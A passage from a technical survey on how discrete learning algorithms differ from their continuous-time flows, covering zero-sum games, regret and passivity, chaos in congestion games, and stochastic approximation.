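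xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η(2yₖ − yₖ₋₁), yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η(2xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

This recursion converges for η < 1/√3, or about 0.577. The table compares the methods on xy, starting at distance 1 with η = 0.1.

| Method | Gradients per player and step | Distance after 100 steps | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps (forward Euler) | 1 | 1.64 | no η |
| Alternating steps (semi-implicit Euler) | 1 | between 0.97 and 1.03 | no η |
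| Implicit Euler | solves an equation | 0.608 | every η > 0 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.608 | η < 1 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.608 | η < 0.577 |

As η shrinks to zero, all five methods have the same circling flow as their limit, so the limit cannot explain why three of them converge. The difference appears in the modified flow. Pan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *A Unified Variational Design of Predictive Mirror Descent in Convex Games*, derive the correction that a predicted gradient adds in general mirror geometry. On xy it is an inward pull of −ηz. The forward Euler step has an error of its own, which pushes outward by ½ηz, so the modified flow of the extragradient and optimistic methods is

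dz/dt = iz − ½ηz

For simultaneous steps, the last term is +½ηz.

Because the plain flow does not converge, proving that these methods converge requires analyzing the algorithm directly. Earlier work had shown that the last iterate of the optimistic gradient method converges in unconstrained problems that are convex for one player and concave for the other. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extends this to constrained problems with an optimistic version of multiplicative weights.

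### Recurrence in games with finitely many options

When players choose among finitely many options, a strategy is a vector x of probabilities, and the strategies cannot spiral out to infinity. Follow the regularised leader is a standard family of learning rules for such games. The player adds up the payoffs p that each option would have earned in a vector of scores q, and then plays the strategy that maximises q·x − h(x). The strictly convex function h, the regulariser, keeps the player from switching abruptly to the current leader. In continuous time,

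dq/dt = p, x = ∇h*(q)

where h*(q), the convex conjugate of h, is the maximum of q·x − h(x) over all strategies. If h is the negative entropy, the flow is replicator dynamics, and forward Euler on the scores gives multiplicative weights.

In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let a and b be the two players' probabilities of heads. Replicator dynamics become

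da/dt = 2a(1 − a)(2b − 1), db/dt = −2b(1 − b)(2a − 1)

Differentiating shows that the product a(1 − a)b(1 − b) never changes. The players therefore move along a closed loop around the equilibrium a = b = ½.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version. If a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium (one that gives every option positive probability), then almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players may use different regularisers, and the result also covers networks in which each pair of connected players plays a zero-sum game.

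The proof uses two facts about the differences between each player's scores, which determine that player's strategy. First, the flow of these differences preserves volume. A player's payoffs depend only on the opponents' strategies, so the velocity of the player's scores does not depend on those scores, and the flow has zero divergence. Second, the flow conserves a quantity whose level sets are bounded. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, a volume-preserving flow in a bounded region keeps returning close to almost every starting point.

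If every equilibrium gives zero probability to some option, the same quantity falls until the players have effectively abandoned the options that no equilibrium uses. They then keep circling among the rest, and the flow converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

### Multiplicative weights move to the boundary

A forward Euler step preserves neither area nor the flow's conserved quantity. On xy, each simultaneous step multiplies areas by 1 + η². The conserved quantity rises because it is a convex function of the scores. The flow's velocity is tangent to a level set of this function, so a straight step in that direction ends outside the convex region that the level set bounds.

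*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an interior equilibrium to the players' strategies never falls under multiplicative weights, and that play moves towards the boundary, where some option has probability zero. The paper extends the result to other regularisers and to decreasing step sizes. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung) also proves convergence to the boundary for every constant step size, although some researchers had expected otherwise because the flow is recurrent.

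In matching pennies with η = 1, players who start at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 reach a = 0.18 and b = 0.48 after four steps, and the product a(1 − a)b(1 − b) falls from 0.060 to 0.037. Near the equilibrium, the log-odds log(a/(1 − a)) and log(b/(1 − b)) follow the same equations as the game xy, up to a sign. A smaller step therefore slows the outward spiral but does not stop it.

Decreasing the step sizes does not bring the players closer to the equilibrium either. On xy, the steps multiply x² + y² by the product of the factors 1 + ηₖ². With ηₖ = 1/√k, this product is K + 1 after K steps and grows without limit. With ηₖ = 1/k, it levels off at about 3.7, so the players end up circling the equilibrium at nearly twice their original distance from it.

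### Regret and time averages

Although the last iterate moves away, the time average can still approach equilibrium. The standard proof uses regret, which compares the player's total payoff with that of the best single option in hindsight:

R = max over j of ∫pⱼdt − ∫p·x dt

For an algorithm, sums over rounds replace the integrals. A learner has no regret if R/T tends to zero as the duration T grows, whatever the payoffs.

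In a two-player zero-sum game, let A be the matrix of the first player's payoffs, and let ā and b̄ be the time averages of the two players' strategies. Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs that the players actually received, which leaves

(max over a of a·Ab̄) − (min over b of ā·Ab) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

The left side is the total the players could gain by deviating from their averages. It is zero exactly when the averages form an equilibrium. So if both learners have no regret, their time averages approach the set of equilibria.

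This argument does not restrict the last iterate. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Adaptive learning in continuous games*, point out that no-regret algorithms may reach an equilibrium, cycle, behave chaotically or diverge, depending on their tuning.

The argument also needs bounded strategies. In the game xy, simultaneous steps give an average y of (x₀ − x_K)/(ηK) after K steps. The numerator grows exponentially, so even the average diverges. With alternating steps, the numerator stays bounded and the average shrinks like 1/K.

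### Passivity and bounded regret are equivalent for flows

A passive system cannot release more energy than it has stored or been supplied. To apply this idea to a learner, fix some strategy x* for comparison. Treat the payoffs p as the input and the difference x − x* as the output. The learner is passive if there is a non-negative stored energy S, depending on the learner's state, such that

S(T) − S(0) ≤ ∫p·(x − x*)dt

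for all payoffs and all durations T. The integral is what the learner earns beyond the payoff of x*, so it equals minus the regret relative to x*. Since S(T) cannot be negative, this regret is at most S(0), however long the game lasts. Cheung and Piliouras (2021), in *Online Optimization in Games via Control Theory*, use this argument to prove that passive learning dynamics have bounded regret.

They prove the converse for lossless dynamics, where the passivity inequality is an equality. A construction from Willems's dissipativity theory covers the general case. Suppose that no payoffs can push the regret relative to x* above some constant, and let the stored energy of a state be the largest regret that future payoffs could cause from there. This energy is finite and non-negative. The regret up to time T plus the largest regret possible afterwards cannot exceed the largest regret possible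 at the start, which is the passivity inequality.

Follow the regularised leader is lossless, with stored energy

S(q) = h*(q) − q·x* + h(x*)

S is never negative, by the definition of h*. Its gradient is x − x*, so dS/dt = p·(x − x*) exactly. For replicator dynamics with n options and equal initial scores, S is initially at most log n, so the regret never exceeds log n.

The lower bound on S is essential. A player who always gives every option the same probability also satisfies the energy equation, but with a function that is linear in the scores. This function has no lower bound, so the regret can grow without limit.

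Energy also explains recurrence. Suppose the comparison strategies are an interior equilibrium. Every option then earns a player the same at that equilibrium, so the supplies p·(x − x*) of the two players add up to zero. The game only moves energy between the learners, and the sum of their stored energies stays constant. This sum is the conserved quantity in the recurrence proof. If the equilibrium lies on the boundary, the supplies add up to zero or less, and the game can drain energy. Cheung and Piliouras also show that any weighted average of such learning rules is lossless and has bounded regret, even if the rules use different regularisers.

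### The energy that forward Euler adds

Cheung and Piliouras leave the extension to discrete time open. A single integrator, which adds up its input, shows what changes. In continuous time, dq/dt = u, and the stored energy ½q² changes at the rate qu, the product of output and input. The integrator is therefore lossless. One forward Euler step, qₖ₊₁ = qₖ + ηuₖ, gives

½qₖ₊₁² − ½qₖ² = ηqₖuₖ + ½η²uₖ²

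The first term on the right is the supplied energy. The second, ½η²u², is an extra gain that is positive whenever the input is nonzero, so the discrete integrator is not passive.

The game xy consists of two integrators in a loop, the first with input −y and the second with input x. Under simultaneous steps, the supplied energies −ηxy and ηxy cancel, but the total energy ½(x² + y²) still rises by ½η²(x² + y²), so the players spiral outward. Under alternating steps, the supplied energies no longer cancel, and the total energy changes by ½η²(xₖ₊₁² − yₖ²). This change switches sign as the players circle, so the gains and losses balance. James Bailey, Gauthier Gidel and Georgios Piliouras showed in 2020 that alternating steps can have bounded regret with a fixed step size.

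The same gain enlarges the regret of multiplicative weights. Suppose that all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. By Taylor's theorem,

S(qₖ₊₁) − S(qₖ) ≤ ηpₖ·(xₖ − x*) + ½η²

The exact second-order term is ½η² times the variance of the payoffs under a strategy between the old and the new one, and this variance is at most 1. Adding up T rounds and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (log n)/η + ½ηT

The flow's bound has only the first term, so its regret stays bounded for any fixed η, and a larger η makes the bound smaller. For the algorithm, a larger η also increases the second term. The algorithm's bound is smallest at η = √(2 log n/T), where it equals √(2T log n). With two options and 10,000 rounds, this gives η ≈ 0.012 and a regret of at most 118. The flow with η = 1 has a regret of at most 0.69 over any duration. Mertikopoulos and colleagues likewise contrast the flow's bounded regret with a worst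 case of order √T in discrete time, and Cheung and Piliouras note that no algorithm can do essentially better against arbitrary payoffs.

An opponent who knows the algorithm can exploit this gap, and Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) compute by how much in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. Against replicator dynamics with m options, the best opponent earns at most (log m)/η more than the value of the game, which is what perfect play would yield. Against multiplicative weights, the best opponent can earn up to ½ηT more than against replicator dynamics. They also give a game in which the extra gain is ½T·tanh(η), which is close to this upper bound when η is small.

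Matching pennies shows how such a gain arises. Suppose the learner wants to match and the opponent alternates between heads and tails. The learner starts with equal probabilities and breaks even on average in the first round. After seeing heads, the learner favours heads, so the opponent wins tanh(η) on average by playing tails. The two rounds' payoffs cancel in the learner's scores, and the cycle repeats. With η = 0.1, the opponent wins about 50 in 1,000 rounds, even though the learner would have broken even by always playing heads or always playing tails. If the learner follows the continuous-time flow instead, each cycle returns the stored energy to its initial value, so the opponent wins nothing.

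A fixed step size does not always lead to regret proportional to T when the opponent is also a learner. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies gradient descent, the case h = ½‖x‖², in games with two options per player and a unique interior equilibrium. After finitely many steps, at least one player is always on the boundary. When a player's scores differ enough, that player plays a single option and their stored energy is linear in the scores, so the second-order gain vanishes.

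As a result, each lap around the equilibrium adds only a bounded amount of energy, and the time a lap takes is proportional to the energy at that point. N laps therefore take on the order of N² steps, while regret grows in proportion to N, so regret after T steps is at most of order √T for any fixed step size. Regret in matching pennies does grow at this rate. The time averages converge to the exact equilibrium, whereas for multiplicative weights with a fixed step size η, the general bound guarantees only that the averages come within order η of equilibrium, measured by how much a player could gain by deviating.

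Randomness adds energy even at the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who draw options at random from their strategies and learn from the results. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, the difference between the payoffs of heads and tails averages zero, but each draw makes it +2 or −2. Its square is always 4, so the expected energy grows. The paper proves that, with a fixed step size, these players spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies.

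### Anticipation as friction

Since the flow conserves energy and forward Euler adds a little, a learner that dissipates enough energy can converge under both. Control engineers often add damping by responding to how fast a signal changes. Let m be a fading average of past payoffs, with dm/dt = λ(p − m), and replace the payoff p in the learning rule with

p + γ(p − m)

where γ and λ are positive. In control notation, the added term is the payoff passed through the filter γs/(s + λ), where s stands for differentiation. The filter blocks constant payoffs and passes on rapid changes, so the learner anticipates where payoffs are heading. Dynamics with such additional memory are called higher-order.

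The total score is then the sum of two parts, q = r + w, with

dr/dt = p, dw/dt = γp − λw

The first part adds up all payoffs, and the second gradually forgets them. In the game xy, each player's choice is such a score. With the stored energy ½r² + w²/(2γ), each player satisfies

d(½r² + w²/(2γ))/dt = pq − (λ/γ)w²

The two players' pq terms cancel, as before. The remaining terms reduce the energy until w is zero for both players. w can stay zero only if the payoffs are also zero, which happens only at the equilibrium. The flow therefore converges for all positive γ and λ, and a fast-forgetting part added to a lossless learner acts as friction.

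Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) recount in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* how earlier researchers used passivity to design higher-order dynamics that converge to mixed equilibria where ordinary learning dynamics fail. Those passivity guarantees are for flows, but on xy they carry over to forward Euler when the step size η is small enough, because each step removes energy of order η and adds only energy of order η². With γ = λ = 1, the eigenvalues of the flow show that forward Euler converges for η < 2 − √3 (about 0.27). At η = 0.1, it eventually shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 3% per step, compared with 0.5% for the extragradient method.

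The optimistic method is a special case of this algorithm. If λ = 1/η, one forward Euler step replaces m with the latest payoff. With γ = 1, the learner then responds to pₖ + (pₖ − pₖ₋₁), which is the optimistic update. The filter's memory lasts only one step, so its effect vanishes from the limiting flow, whereas the friction remains in the limit if λ is fixed.

### A flow that earns at least as much on every payoff path

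Two learners with bounded regret can still receive different payoffs. In an example from Abdelraouf and Shamma, one option has payoff sin t and the other has payoff −sin t. Replicator dynamics average zero, because they are lossless and the scores return to their starting values after every cycle. Smith dynamics, whose regret is not bounded, average about 0.33. If the second option instead has a constant payoff of 0.5, Smith dynamics average only 0.45, while bounded regret guarantees replicator dynamics a long-run average of at least 0.5.

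Abdelraouf and Shamma call replicator dynamics with the filter above anticipatory. They prove that if the anticipatory and ordinary learners both start from equal scores and w = 0, the anticipatory learner's total earnings are at least as high at every time and for every payoff path. Its regret therefore never exceeds log n either. They first use passivity to prove the result near equal payoffs. For arbitrary payoffs, they use optimal control to look for the payoff path least favourable to anticipation, and find that the smallest possible difference in earnings is zero.

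A stored-energy function gives a shorter proof of the general result. Let

V = (h*(r + w) + γh*(r − w/γ))/(1 + γ) − h*(r)

The point r is the weighted average of r + w and r − w/γ, so V is non-negative because h* is convex. Differentiating V and using ∇h*(r + w) for the anticipatory strategy and ∇h*(r) for the ordinary one gives

dV/dt = p·(∇h*(r + w) − ∇h*(r)) − (λ/(1 + γ))w·(∇h*(r + w) − ∇h*(r − w/γ))

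The last product is non-negative because the gradient of a convex function is monotone. The difference in earnings per unit of time is therefore at least dV/dt. Since V starts at zero and never becomes negative, the accumulated difference cannot be negative. The proof works for any regulariser with a smooth h*, not only the entropy.

The guarantee holds for the flow but not for its forward Euler version. Suppose the two options' payoffs alternate between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that the latest payoffs always favor the option that does worse in the next round. With η = 0.1, multiplicative weights lose about 0.05 per round. The anticipatory version with γ = λ = 1 loses about 0.10, because it reacts more strongly to each payoff, one round late. Shrinking η reduces both losses but not their ratio.

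### Predictive mirror descent

Pan and colleagues put the anticipation at a different point in the loop. Their learners evaluate gradients at a predicted strategy instead of correcting the payoffs they have received. Let X be the dual coordinates of all players, E a memory variable, and g the players' combined gradient as a function of the dual coordinates. Without noise, the flow is

dX/dt = −g(X + E), dE/dt = −α(E + βg(X))

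The memory moves towards −βg(X) at a rate set by α. The gradient is then taken at a point about β ahead along the flow, much like the point the extragradient method reaches with its trial step. Pan and colleagues derive these equations as the equilibrium of an auxiliary game in which each player controls both X and E.

The guarantee applies to the flow with continuous random noise, and it is local and covers a finite period. As long as the path stays in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, its expected distance from the equilibrium, measured by a Bregman divergence, decays exponentially towards a floor that depends on the noise and on the bounds used in the proof. The upper bound on the probability of leaving the neighbourhood grows with the length of the period.

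The proof also assumes that, near the equilibrium, the gradient has a component that points away from the equilibrium and grows with distance, so that following the negative gradient already pulls the players inward. The game xy violates this assumption because its combined gradient, (y, −x), is perpendicular to (x, y) everywhere. Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options and an interior equilibrium also violates it, including the biased version of matching pennies on which Pan and colleagues simulate the forward Euler algorithm with a step size of 0.1. The theorem therefore does not cover the circling that motivates the method.

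For the general method, Pan and colleagues prove their bounds only for the flow and test the algorithm only in simulation. For xy without noise, a direct calculation also covers the algorithm. The flow's multipliers satisfy (s − i)(s + α) + αβ = 0, and both solutions have negative real parts for all positive α and β. The flow therefore converges, and so does forward Euler with a sufficiently small step.

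## Three learning rules for a congestion game that share one flow

Unlike the circling flows of zero-sum games, some flows converge from every starting point, but even these can be a poor guide to an algorithm that takes large steps. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) compare three learning rules that have the same convergent flow as their limit in a congestion game, and show that the rules behave completely differently when the steps are large.

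### Two options that pay less when crowded

Each agent in a very large population chooses option A or option B, for example one of two roads, and then meets another agent at random. If both chose the same option, they earn nothing. Otherwise the one who chose A earns γ_A and the one who chose B earns γ_B, both positive. If a share x of the population chooses A, the average payoffs are

u_A = γ_A(1 − x), u_B = γ_B x

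Choose the unit of payoff so that γ_A + γ_B = 1. The two options then pay the same when x = γ_A. This share is the equilibrium, p. For this game, replicator dynamics become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(p − x)

The right side is positive below p and negative above it, so the flow converges to p from any x strictly between 0 and 1. Close to p, deviations decay like exp(−p(1 − p)t).

### Competition, imitation and exponential weights

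Here δ is the step size, ū is the average payoff in the population, and dᵢ = uᵢ − ū is the advantage of option i.

The competition rule comes from biology. The options are genotypes, and the payoff uᵢ is the net number of offspring per individual and unit of time. Over a generation of length δ, the number of individuals of type i grows by the factor 1 + δuᵢ, so the shares become

new xᵢ = xᵢ(1 + δuᵢ)/(1 + δū)

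Computer scientists know this rule as linear multiplicative weights.

Economists derive replicator dynamics from pairwise proportional imitation. Each agent looks at a randomly chosen other agent and, if the other's option pays more, switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference. During a step, a share δxᵢxⱼ(uⱼ − uᵢ) moves from i to j whenever j pays more. Adding the inflows and subtracting the outflows gives

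new xᵢ = xᵢ + δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is exactly forward Euler on the replicator equation, or natural gradient descent on the simplex.

Exponential weights is the multiplicative weights algorithm from the earlier sections, with factors exp(δuᵢ). To second order in δ, the three rules change xᵢ as follows, where v = Σxⱼdⱼ² is the variance of payoffs across the population.

| Rule | Change in xᵢ up to order δ² |
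|---|---|
| Competition | δxᵢdᵢ − δ²xᵢdᵢū |
| Imitation | δxᵢdᵢ |
| Exponential weights | δxᵢdᵢ + ½δ²xᵢ(dᵢ² − v) |

Dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero leaves xᵢdᵢ in every row, which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Any other terms of order δ² would also disappear, so a flow does not determine the learning rule that produced it.

### Equal roads

The symmetric case shows the effect of the second-order terms. Let the payoffs be b − ax and b − a(1 − x), with b ≥ a > 0, so that the equilibrium is x = ½ and no payoff is negative. Each step multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by the slope of the update map at x = ½, so the equilibrium is stable if this slope lies between −1 and 1.

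The option's advantage over the other is a(1 − 2x), so imitation gives

new x = x + δa x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

with slope 1 − aδ/2 at x = ½. Exponential weights has the same slope, because its second-order term is quadratic in the advantages and so has no effect on small deviations. Both rules lose stability at aδ = 4.

The second-order term of the competition rule is proportional to the advantage itself, so it does change the slope. The exact rule divides the whole change by 1 + δū, and at equilibrium ū = b − a/2. The slope is therefore

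1 − (aδ/2)/(1 + δ(b − a/2))

Since b − a/2 is at least a/2, the fraction is always less than 1, so the slope stays between 0 and 1 and the rule never overshoots. When b = a, the slope equals 1/(1 + aδ/2), the factor implicit Euler would give near equilibrium.

| aδ | Flow | Competition, b = a | Competition, b = 10a | Imitation and exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.966 | 0.9 |
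| 1 | 0.607 | 0.667 | 0.952 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.400 | 0.949 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.949 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.948 | −1.5 |

Adding the same constant to both payoffs leaves the flow, imitation and exponential weights unchanged, but it slows the competition rule, because the same advantage shifts the shares less when every genotype has many more offspring. With b = 10a, the rule lags well behind the flow even at aδ = 0.2, because δb is 2. For the rule to stay close to the flow, δ times the payoffs must be small, not just δ times their difference.

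### The thresholds

For unequal roads, with γ_A + γ_B = 1 again, imitation and exponential weights both have slope 1 − δp(1 − p) at equilibrium. The largest meaningful step for imitation, δ*, is the smaller of 4/p² and 4/(1 − p)², because with a longer step more agents could leave an option than had chosen it. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove the following for starting points strictly between 0 and 1.

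| Rule | Always converges to p | Fails to converge from almost every start | Proved chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | every δ | never | never |
| Imitation, p below 1/3 or above 2/3 | every δ up to δ* | never | never |
| Imitation, p between 1/3 and 2/3 | δ ≤ 2/(p(1 − p)) | from there up to δ* | δ close to δ*, if p is between 0.444 and 0.556 |
| Exponential weights, p ≠ ½ | δ ≤ 2/(p(1 − p)) | δ > 2/(p(1 − p)) | every large enough δ |
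| Exponential weights, p = ½ | δ ≤ 8 | δ > 8 | never; a cycle of length two attracts almost every start |

In a run with p = 0.4 and δ = 10, the stability threshold is 8.33 and δ* is 11.1, so the step is too long for convergence but short enough for imitation to make sense.

| Round | Flow at the same time | Competition | Imitation | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
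| 1 | 0.417 | 0.459 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.402 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| Long run | 0.400 | 0.400 | alternates between 0.212 and 0.526 | alternates between 0.108 and 0.692 |

The competition rule converges because its update map is increasing for every δ. A share below p therefore stays below p, and it rises because A has the higher payoff there. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, had already proved that linear multiplicative weights converges in congestion games with any finite number of players and options. They write the factor as 1 − εc for a cost c and allow any ε that keeps it positive. Their proof shows that the game's potential, a common objective that falls whenever a player improves, decreases at every step.

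However, the rule does not converge in every game. In matching pennies, the players' strategies spiral outward near the equilibrium, as they do under exponential weights. This is a counterexample to a theorem stated in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014), which implies that the rule converges in every zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium.

### What chaotic means here

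The paper uses Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's definition of chaos. An update map is Li–Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close infinitely often but move apart again infinitely often, meaning that the distance between the two paths has lower limit zero and a positive upper limit. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of length three is chaotic in this sense and has cycles of every length.

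For exponential weights, the log-odds y = log(x/(1 − x)) make the proof short. One step changes them by

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − δ(xₖ − p)

After three steps, y is lower than at the start exactly when x₀ + x₁ + x₂ > 3p. If p < ½, we can choose a positive x₀ between 3p − 1 and p. Option A is better there, so a large enough step moves almost everyone to A. Then x₁ is close to 1 and the sum exceeds 3p. The share therefore rises after one step and is below its starting value after three. Li, Misiurewicz, Pianigiani and Yorke proved that such a map has a cycle of length three. For p > ½, the same argument works with the options swapped. It fails at p = ½, because 3p − 1 equals p and no x₀ lies between them. Avramopoulos gives an example of such a cycle with two roads, whose costs are x and 10(1 − x), and a learning rate of 5.

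Imitation is chaotic even for equal roads. At p = ½ and the largest allowed step, δ = 16, let z = 2x − 1. The update becomes

new z = 4z³ − 3z

If z = cos θ, the new value is cos 3θ, so each round triples the angle. Two populations that start at x = 0.3 and x = 0.300001 have unrelated values of x after about 12 rounds.

Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) prove in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* that, when the roads are equal, chaos occurs at large δ for a class of imitation rules that treat the two options symmetrically. For unequal roads, they let agents react more strongly to a payoff difference in one direction than in the other. With suitable reaction strengths, imitation becomes chaotic for every p, including values at which the original rule always converges.

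### Chaos that almost no run shows

Li–Yorke chaos is weaker than it sounds. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski warn that the uncountable set in its definition can have length zero, in which case a simulation from a random start would almost surely miss it.

This happens in exponential weights. In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) show that if the equilibrium is p = k/n, where k and n have no common factor, then for sufficiently large δ a single cycle of length n attracts almost every starting point. The reason is that the log-odds divided by δ, w = y/δ, change by p − x per round. When δ is very large, almost everyone chooses A if w is positive and B if w is negative, so w falls by 1 − p in a round on A and rises by p in a round on B. It therefore returns to its old value after n rounds, k of them on A. With p = 2/5, for example,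 almost everyone chooses A in two rounds out of five. Yet the same map is also Li–Yorke chaotic, by the theorem of Falniowski and Mertikopoulos.

At other parameter values, typical runs do look random. The 2026 paper gives strong numerical evidence that, near δ = 31.05 and p = 0.375, there is an update map whose long-run behaviour follows a smooth-looking statistical distribution instead of a cycle. At δ = 26 and p = 0.3868, there are two attracting cycles, of lengths four and six, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

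### Averages that survive chaos

For exponential weights, the flow's equilibrium still gives the correct long-run average. Adding up the log-odds updates over K rounds gives

average of xₖ − p = (y₀ − y_K)/(δK)

Each step moves y by at most δ towards its equilibrium value, possibly past it. So y stays bounded, and the average share converges to p for every step size. Imitation has no such identity, and in the run with p = 0.4 the share averages 0.369 over its cycle.

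Agents can do poorly even when the average share is correct. The average payoff in the population is x(1 − x), so under exponential weights its long-run mean is p(1 − p) minus the variance of x. In the example, this mean is 0.155, compared with a payoff of 0.24 at equilibrium.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to agents who learn at different rates and start from different strategies. Chaos persists, and the average use and cost of each option still converge to their equilibrium values, although an individual agent's average may not converge. The total cost to society is higher than at equilibrium, but in simulations it is sometimes lower on chaotic paths than on regular cycles.

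### What the flow still predicts

Chaos appears only at large δ, which is consistent with the theorem that small steps track the flow over a fixed time. In this game, all three rules also converge to p whenever δ ≤ 8, which is more than the theorem guarantees for small steps.

Over one step of the critical length 2/(p(1 − p)), the flow would reduce a small deviation to 14% of its size. At p = 0.45, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos detect a cycle of length three at δ = 12.5 for imitation and at about 55.5 for exponential weights. Over steps of those lengths, the flow would reduce the deviation to about 5% and a millionth of its size, respectively.

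A modest learning rate can still produce such steps. When users learn by exponential weights and costs are proportional to the number of users, N, the effective step is N log(1/(1 − ε)), where ε is the learning rate. With equal roads and ε = 0.1, the equilibrium loses stability once N exceeds about 76. A modeller who rescales the population to 1 and then takes the continuous limit would miss this instability.

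A modeller can therefore use the flow to find the equilibrium and how fast small deviations from it decay. Whether the equilibrium is stable at a given δ then depends on the discrete rule. For imitation and exponential weights, it is stable when δ times the decay rate is below 2. In this game, that condition also guarantees convergence from every interior starting point, but only because the state is a single number. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a second variable to exponential weights, the agents' memory of how risky one option is. The equilibrium can then be stable while other starting points lead to cycles or chaos.

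Some recent work gives explicit conditions instead of requiring only that the step size be "small enough". *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) identifies regions from which replicator dynamics converge to a chosen equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and gives step sizes for which exponential weights converge to it too. As the number of options grows, these regions cover a rapidly shrinking fraction of the equilibrium's true basin of attraction.

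Larger populations can also make the flow more reliable, depending on how agents update. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) studies finite populations in which agents copy the highest earner and the step shrinks like 1/N, where N is the population size. As N grows, the long-run distribution concentrates near the Birkhoff centre of the continuous dynamics, the closure of the set of points to which its paths keep returning. But in the congestion game with costs proportional to N, a larger population lengthens the effective step.

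## Stochastic gradient descent

In a finite population, each update depends partly on which agents happen to act, and this randomness fades as the steps shrink. Stochastic gradient descent is random too, because it computes each gradient on a mini-batch:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηₖ(∇f(xₖ) + ξₖ)

The noise ξₖ has mean zero at every point x, and its covariance matrix Σ(x) can depend on x. If the step sizes ηₖ shrink to zero at a suitable rate, the noise averages out and the iterates eventually behave like gradient flow. With a fixed step size the noise persists, and a stochastic differential equation (SDE) is usually the better model.

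### Steps that shrink

In 1951, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to find a zero of a function that one can only measure with noise. Their method, stochastic approximation, moves by ηₖ times the latest noisy measurement. The standard conditions on the step sizes are

Σηₖ = ∞ and Σηₖ² < ∞

The condition Σηₖ = ∞ lets the algorithm cover an unlimited amount of time, so it cannot stall before reaching the solution. The condition Σηₖ² < ∞ keeps the total variance of the noise finite. The choice ηₖ = 1/k satisfies both, while 1/k² violates the first and 1/√k violates the second.

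Estimating the mean of a stream of numbers y₁, y₂, … is the simplest case. The loss is the average of ½(x − y)², and with ηₖ = 1/k the update is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (xₖ − yₖ)/k. This makes xₖ₊₁ the average of the first k numbers, which converges to the mean by the law of large numbers. A fixed η gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/η numbers, so the estimate never stops fluctuating.

### The ODE method

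*The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows explicitly that, for a general flow dx/dt = g(x), each update is a forward Euler step plus noise. Lennart Ljung used this connection in an influential 1977 paper. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he summarises the paper as showing that an associated differential equation can determine whether a recursive algorithm with random observations converges.

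To see why, place iterate k at time tₖ = η₁ + … + ηₖ₋₁ and let X(t) be a curve through the iterates. Over a window of length T, the algorithm moves by the sum of ηᵢg(xᵢ) plus the sum of the noise terms ηᵢξᵢ. If the noise terms are uncorrelated with variance at most σ², their sum has variance at most σ²Σηᵢ² over the window. Later windows contain more steps, each smaller, so this variance goes to zero. With ηₖ = 1/k and T = 1, the standard deviation of the summed noise is about 0.26σ in a window starting at step 10 and about 0.025σ in one starting at step 1,000. Without the noise, the algorithm is forward Euler with ever smaller steps, and Grönwall's inequality bounds its distance from the flow.

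The curve X is therefore an asymptotic pseudotrajectory, a notion that Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch introduced in the 1990s. If Φₛ(x) is the point that the flow reaches from x after time s, this means that for every T

max over 0 ≤ s ≤ T of ‖X(t + s) − Φₛ(X(t))‖ → 0 as t → ∞

The comparison restarts the flow from the algorithm's current position each time, so X need not stay close to any single solution. For example, the solutions of dx/dt = 0 are constant. The curve sin(log t) is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of this flow because its speed is at most 1/t, but it oscillates between −1 and 1 forever.

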